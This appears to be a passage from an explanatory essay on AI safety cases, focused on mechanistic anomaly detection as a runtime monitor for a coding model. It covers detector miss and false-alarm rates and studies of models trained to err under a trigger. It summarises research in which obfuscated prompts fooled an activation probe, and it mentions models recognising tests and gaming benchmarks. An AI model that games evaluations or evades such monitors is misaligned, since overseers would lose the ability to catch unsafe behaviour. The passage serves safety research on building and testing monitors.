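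The value of combining sources of evidence depends on whether they fail together. If behavioural tests miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, a probe of its internal activity 30% and monitoring in use 20%, all three will miss it only 0.6% of the time, provided that their failures are independent. Two sets of behavioural tests are probably far from independent, because a model that recognizes one as a test may recognize the other. A probe can fail for other reasons, so even an unreliable one may add more than another thousand tests. For example, in the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering made the behavioural tests more informative, though it did not prove that the model was safe.

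This position seems the best supported so far, but it leaves open whether several imperfect methods can add up to a safety case. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the existing benchmarks. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* puts companies' chance of making such a case below 20% if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years.

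### Flagging unusual mechanisms in use

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, proposed checking, while a model is in use, whether its behaviour has its usual cause. This would make it possible to rely on a mechanism without showing that it covers every input. One of the motivating examples is a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. The system normally predicts that the diamond will be visible because the diamond is there, but it could also do so because someone has put a photograph in front of the lens. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the system's internal activity may differ.

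For the coding model, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Collect tasks on which experts have checked that the model's code is secure.
2. Describe the internal activity that produces the code on these tasks.
3. On each new task, measure how well the description still fits.
4. If it fits poorly, hold the code back for a human reviewer.

A simple version of the third step records the average activity μ on the trusted tasks and its covariance Σ, which captures how the components vary together. The distance of a new activity vector x from the trusted ones is then

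d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If a single component's activity averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6.5 has a distance of 5 standard deviations, which would be very unusual. This distance measures how unusual the activity is, which is only a rough substitute for how unusual the mechanism is.

The safety case could then be limited to showing that the model writes secure code when the usual mechanism is at work and that the detector flags tasks where it isn't. It would no longer have to show that the model writes secure code on every kind of task. In the earlier example, 1% of tasks were of an untested kind and the model might fail on all of them. If the detector catches 90% of these tasks and reviewers find every vulnerability in them, the possible failure rate falls from about 1% to about 0.13%. Most of the remaining failures would come from tasks the detector misses, so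 its miss rate becomes the most important number in the argument.

False alarms would be common. When an adverb came before the verb, Pythia-1b still produced the right verb form, but the agreement circuit no longer controlled it. A detector based on that circuit would probably flag these sentences even though the answers are correct. Circuits in GPT-2 small often failed to carry over from one wording to another, so a detector built from a narrow set of prompts might flag a large share of ordinary use. A broader set would reduce the false alarms, but it could also include some of the behaviour the detector is supposed to catch.

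The usual mechanism can also produce a harmful result. If someone adds a vulnerability to a trusted library, a model that copies code from the library will copy the vulnerability through the same mechanism. The detector would then find nothing unusual, so the safety case would need some other protection.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested several detectors on models trained to answer questions correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another, such as when a particular name appeared in the prompt. Some detectors distinguished the two contexts very well on some tasks, but none worked on every task and model. The researchers thought the approach might be useful when the stakes are low but was not ready for high-stakes use. The miss rates varied too much for a developer to assume they would hold for a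 new model.

Detectors also have to withstand people who try to evade them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues searched for prompts that made a model give harmful answers while a probe classified its internal activity as harmless. The probe's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the prompts still drew harmful answers 90% of the time. The attackers could measure the probe's response and adjust their prompts, an advantage Grosse assumes a model lacks. A developer who relies on such a detector therefore has to keep it out of the model's training and away from attackers, and test it against people trying to defeat it.
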